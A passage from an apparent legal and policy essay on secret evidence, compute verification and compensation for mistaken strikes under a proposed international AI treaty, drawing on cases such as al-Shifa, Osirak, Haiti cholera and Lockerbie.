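Abazi and Eckes argue that Article 105 breaks the European Convention on Human Rights because it lets judges rule without giving the person even a summary of the evidence. Their longer article, *Closed evidence in EU courts*, limits this claim to cases where a court withholds even the essence of the evidence, and it calls other parts of the procedure ambiguous. The judges could solve the problem by applying the minimum they set in *ZZ*, but Article 105 does not require them to. It also does not provide for a special advocate, so nobody would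 speak for the listed person in the closed part of a case.

The General Court (2016) adopted security rules for the procedure, modelled on those for EU SECRET documents, with a special marking called FIDUCIA. There appears to be no public count of how often the procedure has been used, and Abazi and Eckes (2018) discuss its wording without citing a judgment that relied on it. Governments may still prefer evidence they can disclose. In Aisha Qadhafi's case, for example, the EU Council relied on her public statements.

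### What governments show the Ombudsperson

The UN Ombudsperson sees secret evidence only when a government agrees to share it. The office's *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information* lists 21 governments with standing terms for sharing such evidence, one fewer than the office counted in 2024, and a separate arrangement with Syria. Only Austria and Romania have signed formal agreements, and Romania's took eighteen months to enter into force. The other 19 governments made less formal arrangements.

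Fifteen of the 21 governments are European. The United States, which had proposed many of the names after September 2001, did not join until November 2015. China, Russia and all African countries have no standing arrangement, and Iraq is the only Middle Eastern country that has one. These are large gaps, because much of the evidence about people listed for links to Al-Qaida and ISIL is likely to be in the countries where the two groups operated.

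The arrangements settle in advance how the Ombudsperson may receive secret information and how much of it can appear in a report. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) points out that strict deadlines leave little time to negotiate these terms once a petition has arrived. The petitioner may never see the material, but the office still considers the Ombudsperson's access worthwhile because it means someone independent of the governments has examined the material.

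European judges have not accepted this kind of review as a substitute for a court. In *Chahal*, a panel chaired by an appeal judge had seen all the security evidence against a man whom Britain wanted to deport. The European Court of Human Rights held that the panel was not a court. The man had no lawyer at the panel's hearing and received only an outline of the case against him. The panel could only advise the minister, and its advice was secret. The Ombudsperson's petitioners are better off, since they can have a lawyer and now receive a redacted report, but the Ombudsperson cannot decide the case.

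### The originator's veto

Intelligence services share information under the rule of originator control, also known as the third-party rule, which forbids the recipient to pass it on without the originator's consent. Kartalova (2024), in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information*, explains that the originator can refuse without giving reasons and that the refused party has no appeal. Services often avoid asking, because a request may suggest that something has gone wrong and make the originator reconsider what it shares. The rule is hard to enforce legally, but services have a common interest in following it, because a service that broke it would expose others' sources and soon receive less information.

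Kartalova gives the example of Europol, the EU's police agency. The group of European and national parliamentarians that oversees Europol needs the originator's written consent to see classified information, so some of its questions go unanswered.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden do not treat an oversight body as a third party, so it can see foreign material that the national service already holds, according to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. In 2015 the Council of Europe recommended this approach to its members, warning that oversight would otherwise be subject to "an effective veto by foreign bodies". The passage is reprinted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took the same position, according to a footnote in the European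 Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

An international reviewer cannot use this solution because it is not part of any state. It has no intelligence service to check claims, and it cannot order a government to open its files. Its staff may come from countries that spy on one another, which makes governments more reluctant to consent to disclosure. If one government passes a report to a second, which passes it to an enforcement body, the reviewer may need the first government's permission, but the second may refuse to identify the first.

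The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, faced this problem with Iran. Several governments had given it documents, known as the "alleged studies", that pointed to work on nuclear weapons. Iran called them forgeries and asked for the originals or copies. The *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* said that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran". In another statement, ElBaradei called on the governments to let the agency share copies. He also told Iran to specify which parts were accurate and to give the agency access to documents and people. Iran therefore had to rebut documents that its own experts could not examine.

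Iran's complaint about the procedure was reasonable, even though there were grounds for the suspicion. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

The agency had reached the opposite result in 2003, when it obtained documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Governments had cited the claim publicly for months. The agency, an outside reader allowed to check the papers against other records, found the fault quickly. Its experts compared the letterheads and signatures with genuine correspondence, and ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

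### The evidence against a covert AI project

An enforcement body would probably build its case from several kinds of evidence, some much easier to share than others.

| Evidence | What the accused could see | What an independent laboratory could recheck | What could stay secret during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Its own alleged purchases, with dates and serial numbers | The maker's records, customs papers and a count of the chips | What the chips compute, and the seller's other customers |
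| Power use | The readings for its own site | A new reading at the meter | The site's programs and data |
| Satellite images | A commercial image of the same place | The commercial archive, or a new image | What government satellites can see |
| Network traffic | Perhaps only dates and volumes | The recording, but not the original transmission | The contents of the messages |
| Whistleblowers | The allegation without the name | Any files the informant supplied | The informant's identity, unless very few people knew the facts |

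Chip records are the most promising basis for a fair case. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites. The accused already knows what it bought, so the enforcement body can usually disclose this evidence without exposing anyone, unless it came from an informant inside a smuggling ring.

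But a missing shipment shows only that nobody can account for the chips. The buyer may have resold them, or a thief may have taken them. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, which would help a smuggler and might make the registered owner a suspect.

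Commercial satellite images often allow the enforcement body to replace a secret exhibit with an open one. If a spy satellite spots new cooling equipment on a roof, the body can buy a commercial picture of the same roof and show it to the operator. The picture shows that the equipment exists, but not what the computers inside are doing.

Intercepted network traffic is the hardest evidence to share, because even the date and route of a message may reveal where the listening device is. A laboratory can check a recording for signs of tampering, but it has to trust the service that made it. The operator's network logs might contradict the recording, but the operator would need to know which week to check.

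Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, since they have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claim. But an informant may be mistaken or hold a grudge. In *Doorson v Netherlands* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted evidence from anonymous witnesses whom the defence lawyer had questioned without the defendant present, but said that a conviction should not rest solely or decisively on such statements. A special advocate could question a whistleblower in an AI case in the same way.

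The enforcement body can avoid many of these difficulties by using secret intelligence to decide where to look, then collecting evidence it can disclose. An informant's tip might lead inspectors to a hall full of undeclared chips, and the body could then prove the chips were there without relying on the informant. This requires access to the site, so it works when a pause is followed by an inspection. If the body wants to attack a site that inspectors cannot enter, most of its evidence may stay secret.

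### Checking computation without reading the code

The crucial question is usually what the chips computed. External readings, such as power use, are a poor guide to this when a capable government is trying to deceive the verifier. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might be able to classify the work if they had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each known type of work looks like in the readings.

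A more direct method is to rerun some of the work. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done and hands over the programs and data for a sample of entries. A verifier repeats part of each computation in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak. If the results match, the verifier accepts that the chips spent the recorded hours as declared. The verifier clears the operator once the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

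A lower legal limit on the size of a computing run catches smaller projects, but it also makes an operator's innocence much harder to prove. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which would take an H100 chip about 560,000 hours at half its rated speed. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and its operator would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single run above the limit. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the lower end of Stauffacher's range, accounting for about 37% would be enough.

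Other methods would reveal less. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that a group of, say, 128 could answer users' questions but not efficiently join a large training run. They would need to see the cables and monitor the equipment, but not see the code. The tamper-proof enclosures proposed for licensed chips could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, without showing the contents to an inspector. Existing chips also have protected areas that run only mutually approved programs, though Scher and Thiergart doubt these would withstand a well-resourced government.

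Most of these methods would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version of the enclosure in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Rerunning work also helps only operators who have kept the right records. A company that first hears about the register when inspectors arrive cannot reconstruct a year of computation, so the rules would have to specify beforehand what operators must save.

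Research on these methods focuses on missed violations and covers false alarms much less. Scher and Thiergart describe verification as typically a matter of "detecting violations" and give rough estimates of feasibility and development time, but a judge would also need to know how often a method wrongly flags an innocent site. Rerunning a training program to check it can produce false alarms, because the same program can give slightly different numbers on different equipment. If the verifier demands an exact match, honest operators will fail, but if it tolerates large differences, a cheat may be able to hide forbidden work within them. Before a tribunal relied on any such test, independent laboratories could try it on sites known to be lawful and publish how many it flagged.

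### When the proof of innocence is secret

The accused may also have secrets to protect. A suspicious building might be a military data centre that decodes foreign signals or simulates weapons within the treaty's limits. Its government could disprove the accusation by admitting inspectors, but a rival might have made the accusation to get them inside. A commercial operator has a similar problem, because the programs on its machines belong to customers who never agreed to an inspection. An AI company could expose its most valuable methods by proving that it had used them on a permitted scale.

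Courts already have ways to protect ordinary business secrets, whichever party holds them. Under Article 103 of its rules, the General Court can examine a party's confidential material without showing it to the opponent while deciding how to treat it. The court may then disclose the material in return for promises about how it will be used, or order a summary. An AI tribunal could let a company show its logs to the judges and technical experts, and give the accusing government only their conclusion. Governments would be slower to trust such a tribunal with military secrets, especially if its experts came from rival states.

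For a military site, inspectors could begin with the check that reveals least. Counting the chips might show that the site was too small to have broken the limit. If the site was large enough, inspectors could examine the connections between the chips, and ask for a sealed rerun of selected work only if doubts remained. Each step would reveal a little more, and the government could stop once it had answered the accusation.

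The government might also refuse an inspection. The panel could fairly treat a refusal as evidence against the site if neutral inspectors had asked only to count the chips. A refusal to hand the site's code to a rival would prove very little, because a government with nothing illegal to hide would also refuse.

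## Who pays when the enforcer hits the wrong target?

Careful review makes mistakes rarer, but a body that destroys property on suspicion will sometimes destroy the property of an innocent owner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not provide for compensation, so the owner would have to rely on existing law. People have sought compensation that way after several mistaken or contested attacks, and after harm done by international bodies. Most got nothing, often because no court would hear the claim.

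### A medicine factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after Al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American ships fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Bill Clinton said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden's network and produced an ingredient of nerve gas. Its owners said it produced more than half the medicines used in Sudan.

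The main evidence was a soil sample from near the factory, which the CIA said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The 9/11 Commission later examined how Clinton's advisers had weighed this evidence. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the White House, had initially warned that they needed "much better intelligence" and that the factory's link to bin Laden was "rather uncertain". Senior State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation, but they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had asked himself what would happen if the United States spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

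The factory's owner, Salah Idris, had European laboratories test samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that the laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance EMPTA breaks down into. When EMPTA was added to Sudanese soil in a test, less than 2% was recoverable after five days. EMPA probably lasts for years, so it should still have been there if the factory had spilled EMPTA. The CIA's sample had supposedly waited a month for analysis, which makes it harder to explain how any EMPTA was left. But Idris paid for the study, and the laboratories did not have the CIA's sample.

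The New York Review of Books cited courtroom testimony by a man named al-Fadl that partly corroborated the claim that Al-Qaida was working on chemical weapons in Khartoum. Even if it was, that would not show that this factory was involved. Clinton and Berger told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought the strike was right, but the commission knew of no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment.

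American officials attacked the factory without knowing that Idris owned it. They then accused him of ties to bin Laden and froze his bank accounts, and he sued. According to *US admits Sudan bombing mistake* (Marshal, 1999), the government was due to answer him in court on 3 May 1999 but released the money that day instead. Democracy Now! reported that the Treasury gave no apology or explanation.

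Idris had no such success over the factory. He and his company first claimed $50 million, arguing that the government had taken their property. They lost in 2003 and again on appeal in 2004. In a second lawsuit they claimed at least $50 million for negligence and trespass, arguing that officials had analysed the soil sample carelessly. A district judge dismissed that suit in 2005. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* quotes the ruling that Clinton had made a policy judgment, "whether inaccurate or not", for which the United States was "absolutely immune".

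Idris had dropped his demand for money by the time of the better-known ruling, in June 2010. He was instead asking the judges to declare that the refusal to compensate him broke international law and that officials had defamed him, and to order a retraction. The full D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). It relied on the political question doctrine, which keeps American judges out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. Calling the strike a mistake would have required the judges to guess what Clinton would have done with better information. They added that they were not implying the strike was justified.

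The same judges noted that the Constitution appears to require a later hearing when the government seizes property it believes belongs to an enemy. An owner could therefore expect more legal protection if the government froze his assets than if it destroyed them with a missile. Idris recovered his accounts in under nine months, but he never got a hearing on the merits of his claim over the factory.

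Under a 2020 agreement, Sudan later paid the United States $335 million for victims of the embassy bombings and other attacks, although it denied any part in them. The settlement included no money for the factory. Bettauer (2023), in *The United States Settles Claims Against Sudan*, notes that such settlements tend to be reciprocal, but this one was not.

### A reactor near Baghdad

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, according to the United Nations University's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024). The Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* also said that Iraq was "entitled to appropriate redress" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility.

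Unlike Idris, Iraq had a finding in its favour from the UN's most powerful body. But the Council named no sum or deadline and appointed nobody to assess the damage. The UN General Assembly repeated in 1986 that Iraq was entitled to compensation. In 2010 Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, told his foreign ministry to ask the UN whether Iraq could still get the money, the news agency JTA reported. Groisman's *Better late than never* describes a senior Iraqi parliamentarian demanding it again in 2016. There appears to be no public record of any payment, and these demands strongly suggest that Israel never made one.

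The attack may also have failed as enforcement. Fields argues in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the attack drove Iraq's nuclear programme underground and made Saddam Hussein want the bomb more.

Iran has since used the Osirak precedent, citing Resolution 487 in June 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites (The New Region, *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites*, 2025). After the war of 2026, it demanded that the United States pay for the damage. President Donald Trump replied in August that Iran should compensate the people it had harmed over the past fifty years (Scripps News, *Trump now seeks compensation from Iran*, 2026). In November, Iran's foreign minister was still demanding payment, arguing that the Security Council had not authorised the American attacks (Dunya News, *Araghchi calls on US to pay compensation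 for war damage*, 2026). There is no tribunal to hear either claim, so each government can respond to the other's demand with its own.

### The weapons Iraq no longer had

Iraq is also the largest modern case of force based on a mistaken belief about hidden weapons. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away. In less than four months they carried out more than 700 inspections at some 400 sites. They found a small number of empty chemical warheads, and missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. Iraq destroyed about seventy of these missiles under their supervision. The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that there was no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

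Hans Blix, who led the other teams, said that Iraq had still not accounted for chemical and biological agents it had once possessed, and that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. American troops found several thousand chemical shells over the following years, but these dated from before 1991.

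Saddam Hussein had contributed to the mistake by obstructing inspectors in the 1990s and by letting his neighbours think he might still have the weapons. An AI developer who hid chips for an innocent reason would put an enforcement body in a similar position, and a fair scheme might reduce the developer's compensation because of the concealment. Iraq received no reparations for the 2003 invasion, and it continued paying reparations for its own 1990 invasion of Kuwait until 2022.

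### When governments choose to pay

Governments sometimes pay for their mistakes. In 1973 Israeli agents in Lillehammer, Norway, shot dead Ahmed Bouchiki, a Moroccan waiter whom they mistook for someone else. Twenty-three years later, Israel agreed to compensate his family. The parties kept the sum secret, but JTA cited a report that it was about $400,000.

Israel also paid $20 million to the families of ten people killed in its 2010 raid on a Turkish flotilla carrying aid to Gaza, according to The Forward's *Israel Pays $20M Compensation To Gaza Flotilla Victims*. Israel had defended the raid, but it wanted to restore relations with Turkey, which had made compensation a condition. The families had a government with something to offer in return. A company that had hidden its work from its own government, or that operated in an isolated state, would not have that help.

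Bystanders can have a better chance of compensation than targets, because paying them does not call the operation itself into question. When American agents raided a Seattle branch of the Barakaat money-transfer network in November 2001, they also harmed Somali shopkeepers in the same building. The government later agreed to pay the shopkeepers restitution, according to the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group.

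### Cholera in Haiti and the UN's immunity

An international enforcement body would probably be even harder to sue than a government. Immunity prevents a court from hearing a claim, whether or not the defendant did anything wrong. States generally have immunity in one another's courts, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that it covers even grave wrongs committed by armed forces during a war. International organisations have it so that no member state can control them through its own judges. But a state can usually be sued in its own courts for at least some things, while an international organisation has no courts of its own unless its members create them.

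In October 2010 UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera into Haiti, and sewage from their base carried it into a river. By one estimate cited in *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, the epidemic killed 10,000 people and made close to a million ill. Victims asked the UN for compensation, but in 2013 it refused to consider their claims because doing so would involve a review of "political and policy matters". The victims then sued in New York.

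The victims argued that the UN could not keep its immunity if it did not provide the alternative required by its own immunity treaty. Section 2 of that treaty gives the UN immunity unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case, and Section 29 obliges it to provide another way of settling certain disputes. The UN's agreement with Haiti had also promised a claims commission, which nobody ever set up.

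A district judge rejected this argument in January 2015 because the UN had not expressly waived its immunity, as Opinio Juris' *SDNY Finds UN Immune in Haiti Cholera Case* (2015) explains. The Second Circuit (2016) agreed in August 2016. It treated the main question as whether the UN's immunity depended on meeting its duty in Section 29, and held that it did not, so the UN could keep its immunity even if it breached that duty.

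Philip Alston, a UN expert on poverty and human rights, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, argued that the ruling proved Alston wrong about the law, but that the UN should now offer the victims some process of its own.

The UN apologised that December and announced a plan to raise $400 million for Haiti, part of it for the victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and by 2020 governments had given about 5% of the total.

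In *LaVenture*, other victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity in advance by repeatedly saying it would accept liability for damage done by peacekeepers, except in cases of "operational necessity". The courts rejected that too. The same exception would be a serious problem in an AI treaty. Property damage is incidental to peacekeeping, but destroying data centres would be an enforcement body's job, so the exception could cover nearly every claim against it.

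### Kosovo: findings without payment

In 2006, the UN set up the Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear complaints against UNMIK, the UN mission that governed Kosovo after the 1999 war. The panel's *Annual report 2014* described it as the only mechanism dealing with violations by a UN field mission. Its members, who were independent lawyers, could decide whether UNMIK was responsible and make recommendations, but they could not order compensation.

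The panel closed 527 cases and found violations in 83 of the last 88, according to IntelliNews. Many concerned poor investigations of killings and disappearances. In one of its last cases, the panel ruled for families whom UNMIK had housed in camps contaminated with lead, and two UN rapporteurs urged the UN to apologise and pay them (CGLJ's *Kosovo Panel*). The UN instead opened another voluntary fund, for community projects, which attracted hardly any money.

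In a passage of its final report quoted by Prishtina Insight, the panel wrote that it had "obtained no redress for the complainants" and that UNMIK had victimised them twice, first by the violation and then by raising their hopes. In *SRSG’s statement to the press*, the head of UNMIK welcomed the report and thanked the panel. UNMIK could defeat the panel's recommendations by doing nothing, because they lacked the reverse-consensus rule that protects the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations.

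The European Union took over much of the police and justice work in Kosovo in 2008 with a mission called EULEX. Two people known as KS and KD, whose relatives were killed or disappeared in 1999, sued the EU for damages over the mission's failure to investigate properly. The General Court declined to hear the case because the EU treaties largely keep its judges out of foreign and security policy, according to CEJE (2024), a centre for European legal studies.

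On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice partly reversed this. Under the ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Common foreign and security policy (CFSP)* (2024), EU judges may examine acts and omissions not directly linked to political or strategic choices. The Court sent the case back to the General Court without awarding damages.

Genini's *The Role of the Political Question Doctrine* treats this as a European version of the American rule that defeated Idris. The European version leaves claimants more room because courts can review a mission's daily work, even if they can't review its strategy. A decision to attack an AI project would probably count as strategic under either rule. Checking the address, testing the sample and questioning the informant are closer to daily work, and a treaty could say explicitly that a tribunal may review them. Idris's lawyers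 tried to draw this distinction and failed, so the treaty's drafters should not leave it to the judges.

### Fifty thousand euros

Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that works on electricity projects, won damages. In May 2011 the EU froze its assets for allegedly supplying equipment to an undeclared nuclear site. The company sued, and the EU Council could not prove the allegation.

To win damages from the EU, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual harm, and a causal link between them. In November 2014 the General Court found that the Council had committed such a breach by sanctioning the company Safa Nicu without checking the facts or gathering evidence. European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014) reports that Safa Nicu claimed €7.66 million plus interest, including €2 million for harm to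 its reputation. It received €50,000, less than 1% of the claim.

The award covered only non-material damage, chiefly to the company's reputation (Council of the European Union, 2015). The judges thought the company had not proved its business losses. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Justice left the award unchanged in May 2017 (The National Law Review, *European Court of Justice Judgment on Damages for Unlawful European Union Sanctions*).

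A second Iranian case ended similarly. The EU listed a businessman named Mahmoudian and his company, Fulmen, in 2010. In 2019 he won €71,000 for damage to his reputation and daily life, but nothing for his financial losses, according to Tehran Bureau. The EU courts thus accept that annulling a listing may not be enough to repair the harm, but they award little unless claimants can document their losses. This could be harder for an AI company, because the enforcement body may have destroyed the machines that held its contracts and accounts.

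### When do member states have to answer?

The general rules on what an international body owes are in the 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, written by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts texts for the UN. The articles are not a treaty, and some of them go beyond settled law, but courts use them.

Under the articles, an organisation is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or, if neither is enough, offering an apology or another form of satisfaction. Immunity does not remove this duty, but it often leaves the victim with nowhere to enforce it.

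If a state lends troops to an organisation, the articles attribute what they do to whoever has effective control of the particular act. A state does not become responsible merely by being a member. It has to answer in some other circumstances, including when it:

- knowingly helps the organisation commit the wrong, or directs or coerces it into doing so
- uses the organisation to evade one of its own obligations
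- accepts responsibility, or leads the victim to rely on its doing so.

Dutch courts have applied the effective control test. In July 1995 Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, sent Muslim men away from their base, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The UN was immune, but in 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for three of the deaths because it had shared control over the evacuation. In 2019 the court held the state liable for 10% of the damages owed to the families of about 350 others.

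The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to hold up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's law lords held that its members did not have to pay its creditors. If the members of an AI enforcement body were likewise not liable for its debts, and the body had few assets of its own, the owner of a bombed data centre could go uncompensated.

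If the body gave the orders, it would be responsible. If it only authorised a member to attack, as under the draft treaty, the member would be responsible for its own attack, and the body might be as well if it had authorised something it was itself forbidden to do. But the 2011 articles apply only to wrongful acts. If the treaty allowed action on "credible evidence", a state that attacked the wrong site after reasonable checks might not have breached it, and in that case might owe a fellow member's company nothing. To guarantee compensation, the treaty would have to create a duty to pay for honest mistakes.

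### Designs for an AI regime

A treaty could first waive the body's immunity. The waiver could cover only claims before a single tribunal, where companies and individuals could sue directly, so that the body would not be exposed to every national court. The waiver should be written into the treaty, because the Haiti cases show that a promise to settle disputes gives claimants little protection when the organisation can decide later whether to keep it.

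The treaty could also impose strict liability, under which the body pays for a mistaken attack however careful it was. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to show that anyone had been careless. It claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million in 1981.

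Strict liability suits secret operations because the owner can claim compensation without seeing how the body assessed its intelligence. But someone must still decide whether the body made a mistake. People still disagree about whether al-Shifa was one, although nobody disputed whose satellite had fallen on Canada. The body should have to prove that the site was a covert AI project, since it chose to destroy the evidence. This rule would occasionally compensate a guilty developer. The body could reduce that risk by copying the files or taking some of the chips before it destroyed the rest.

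A judgment is worth little if the enforcement body cannot pay it, so members should pay into a fund before anything goes wrong. The voluntary appeals for Haiti and Kosovo raised almost nothing because by then governments had no reason to contribute. By contrast, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea must pay into the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills, and victims do not have to prove fault. An AI fund could likewise charge member states, or the buyers of advanced chips, in proportion to their computing power.

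At 2025 prices, the chips at a site with 10,000 H100s would be worth about $310 million. In the earlier invented example, the fund would owe innocent owners about $3 billion for chips alone if the body destroyed every flagged site immediately, and about $300 million if it reviewed the sites first. Having to pay for its mistakes would therefore give the body a financial reason to review sites before destroying them.

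Hitting the wrong data centre would harm its customers as well as its owner. There may be thousands of them, too many for a tribunal to hear separately. A mass-claims commission can handle that many by grouping similar claims and paying standard amounts. The UN Compensation Commission did this after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims, paid a fixed sum such as $2,500 to many people who had been forced to flee, and examined the larger losses individually. It awarded $52.4 billion in all, using money from Iraq's oil revenue. The Security Council could impose that arrangement because Iraq had lost the war. An enforcement body's members would have to accept such a commission before they knew who would be paying.

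### Would liability deter necessary action?

The main objection to all these designs is that they could make the body too cautious. Officials who order a mistaken attack face a bill and a scandal, while those who prevent a catastrophe may never be able to prove they did. If they hesitate to attack a project that really is dangerous, the harm could far exceed the price of any data centre. Governments might also refuse to join a treaty that made them pay for protecting everyone else.

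Al-Shifa offers some evidence for this. The 9/11 Commission thought that the weak evidence about the factory, the failure to kill bin Laden, and the partisan attacks on Clinton probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden, though Berger denied feeling constrained. But the United States never paid for the factory, so any hesitation came from embarrassment, and refusing to compensate Idris did not prevent it.

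The prospect of a $300 million bill is also unlikely to stop officials who believe that a project could kill everyone. It is more likely to deter officials when the evidence is weak and the danger remote, and some hesitation is useful in those cases.

A fund can reduce the problem further by separating payment from blame. The United States did this for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose now pays for a programme that compensates injured people without requiring proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. An AI fund could pay the owner within months, while a separate inquiry examined how the mistake happened. Officials who acted honestly would not be personally liable.

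The separation should not be complete, because a body that paid nothing for its mistakes would have less reason to avoid them. The fund could recover part of each payment from the body's budget, and more from a government that supplied false evidence or ignored contrary evidence.

The fund also should not pay claimants to keep quiet, as a secret settlement can. By 2010 Idris was no longer asking for money, but he still wanted the United States to withdraw the claim that he was connected to bin Laden. A tribunal could state publicly that a site had not been a covert AI project without finding anyone at fault for the attack.

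## Who could make a powerful enforcer obey a ruling?

The judges who ruled for Kadi had no authority over the Security Council, but they had leverage because, as Biersteker and van den Herik point out, UN sanctions work only if governments carry them out. By annulling an EU regulation, the Court of Justice could end the asset freeze in 27 countries. An enforcement body that can bomb a data centre, break into its network or switch off its chips might not need governments' help, so a court would need another way to make it comply.

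### Enforcement without helpers

Other governments can make an air strike harder, but they may not be able to stop it. In April 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory on the way from Britain to Libya. The aircraft flew around both countries and bombed Tripoli.

A cyberattack needs even less cooperation, because a government can run one from its own territory. If the operator never learns who was responsible, it has nobody to sue.

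If licensed chips stop working when their licence expires, governments can shut down a project by doing nothing. To reverse the shutdown, a judge would have to make those governments sign a new licence, which is harder than forbidding an attack that has not yet happened. The tribunal could restore the chips without the governments' help only if it held its own signing key.

### Lockerbie: new law after the hearing

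The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decides cases only between states, which must have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Charter gives it no express power to annul the Security Council's decisions, and the court said in 1971 that it had no general power to review them. It came closest to testing that limit in a dispute over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which killed 270 people at Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988.

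The United States and the United Kingdom accused two Libyans of the bombing and demanded that Libya surrender them and pay compensation. Libya argued that the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, allowed it to try the men itself. On 3 March 1992 it sued both countries at the ICJ and asked the court to forbid them from using any coercion against Libya while the case was pending.

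The hearing ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 748, which ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions from 15 April. On 14 April the judges rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the American case, *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). They provisionally reasoned that Libya and the United States had to obey the Council, and that Article 103 put this duty above the Montreal Convention. They left open the resolution's final legal effect.

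Several judges were uneasy. Shigeru Oda, who presided, wrote that the Council must have known it was acting before the court could reach a considered decision. Mohamed Shahabuddeen observed that demanding compensation meant assuming the suspects were guilty before they had been tried. In a dissent, Mohammed Bedjaoui argued that Libya's rights had deserved protection until the resolution removed them. Even he thought the judges had to presume at that early stage that the resolution was valid.

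The legal scholar Thomas Franck thought the majority had "rather softly" assumed a power of review. On his reading, the judges had checked the Council's order and found it lawful, when they could have held that they had no right to check it. This is hard to confirm because the judges' own order is so brief.

Resolution 748 passed with ten votes, one more than it needed, including the votes of the two governments that Libya was suing. If those two governments had abstained, the resolution would have failed. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. An AI treaty could prevent this by barring parties to a case from voting on it and by exempting cases already before the tribunal from rule changes.

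The ICJ partly adopted the second of these protections in February 1998. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that the Council's resolutions had left the judges nothing to decide. The judges held by large majorities that they could hear the case, because Libya had filed it before the Council adopted Resolution 748. They put off deciding, until a full trial, whether the resolutions defeated Libya's claims. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, finding no basis in the Charter for judicial review of the Council.

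Libya surrendered the two men in April 1999 to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, which convicted one and acquitted the other. The governments dropped the ICJ case in 2003, before it reached a full trial.

African governments had probably done as much as the judges to bring about this compromise. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the UN's restrictions on flights to Libya in September unless the US and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments proposed holding it in the Netherlands. The victims' families were also pressing for a trial, so the threat may not have been decisive, but like the Kadi judgments, it put at risk the cooperation on which the sanctions depended.

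### Tadić: judges the Council needed

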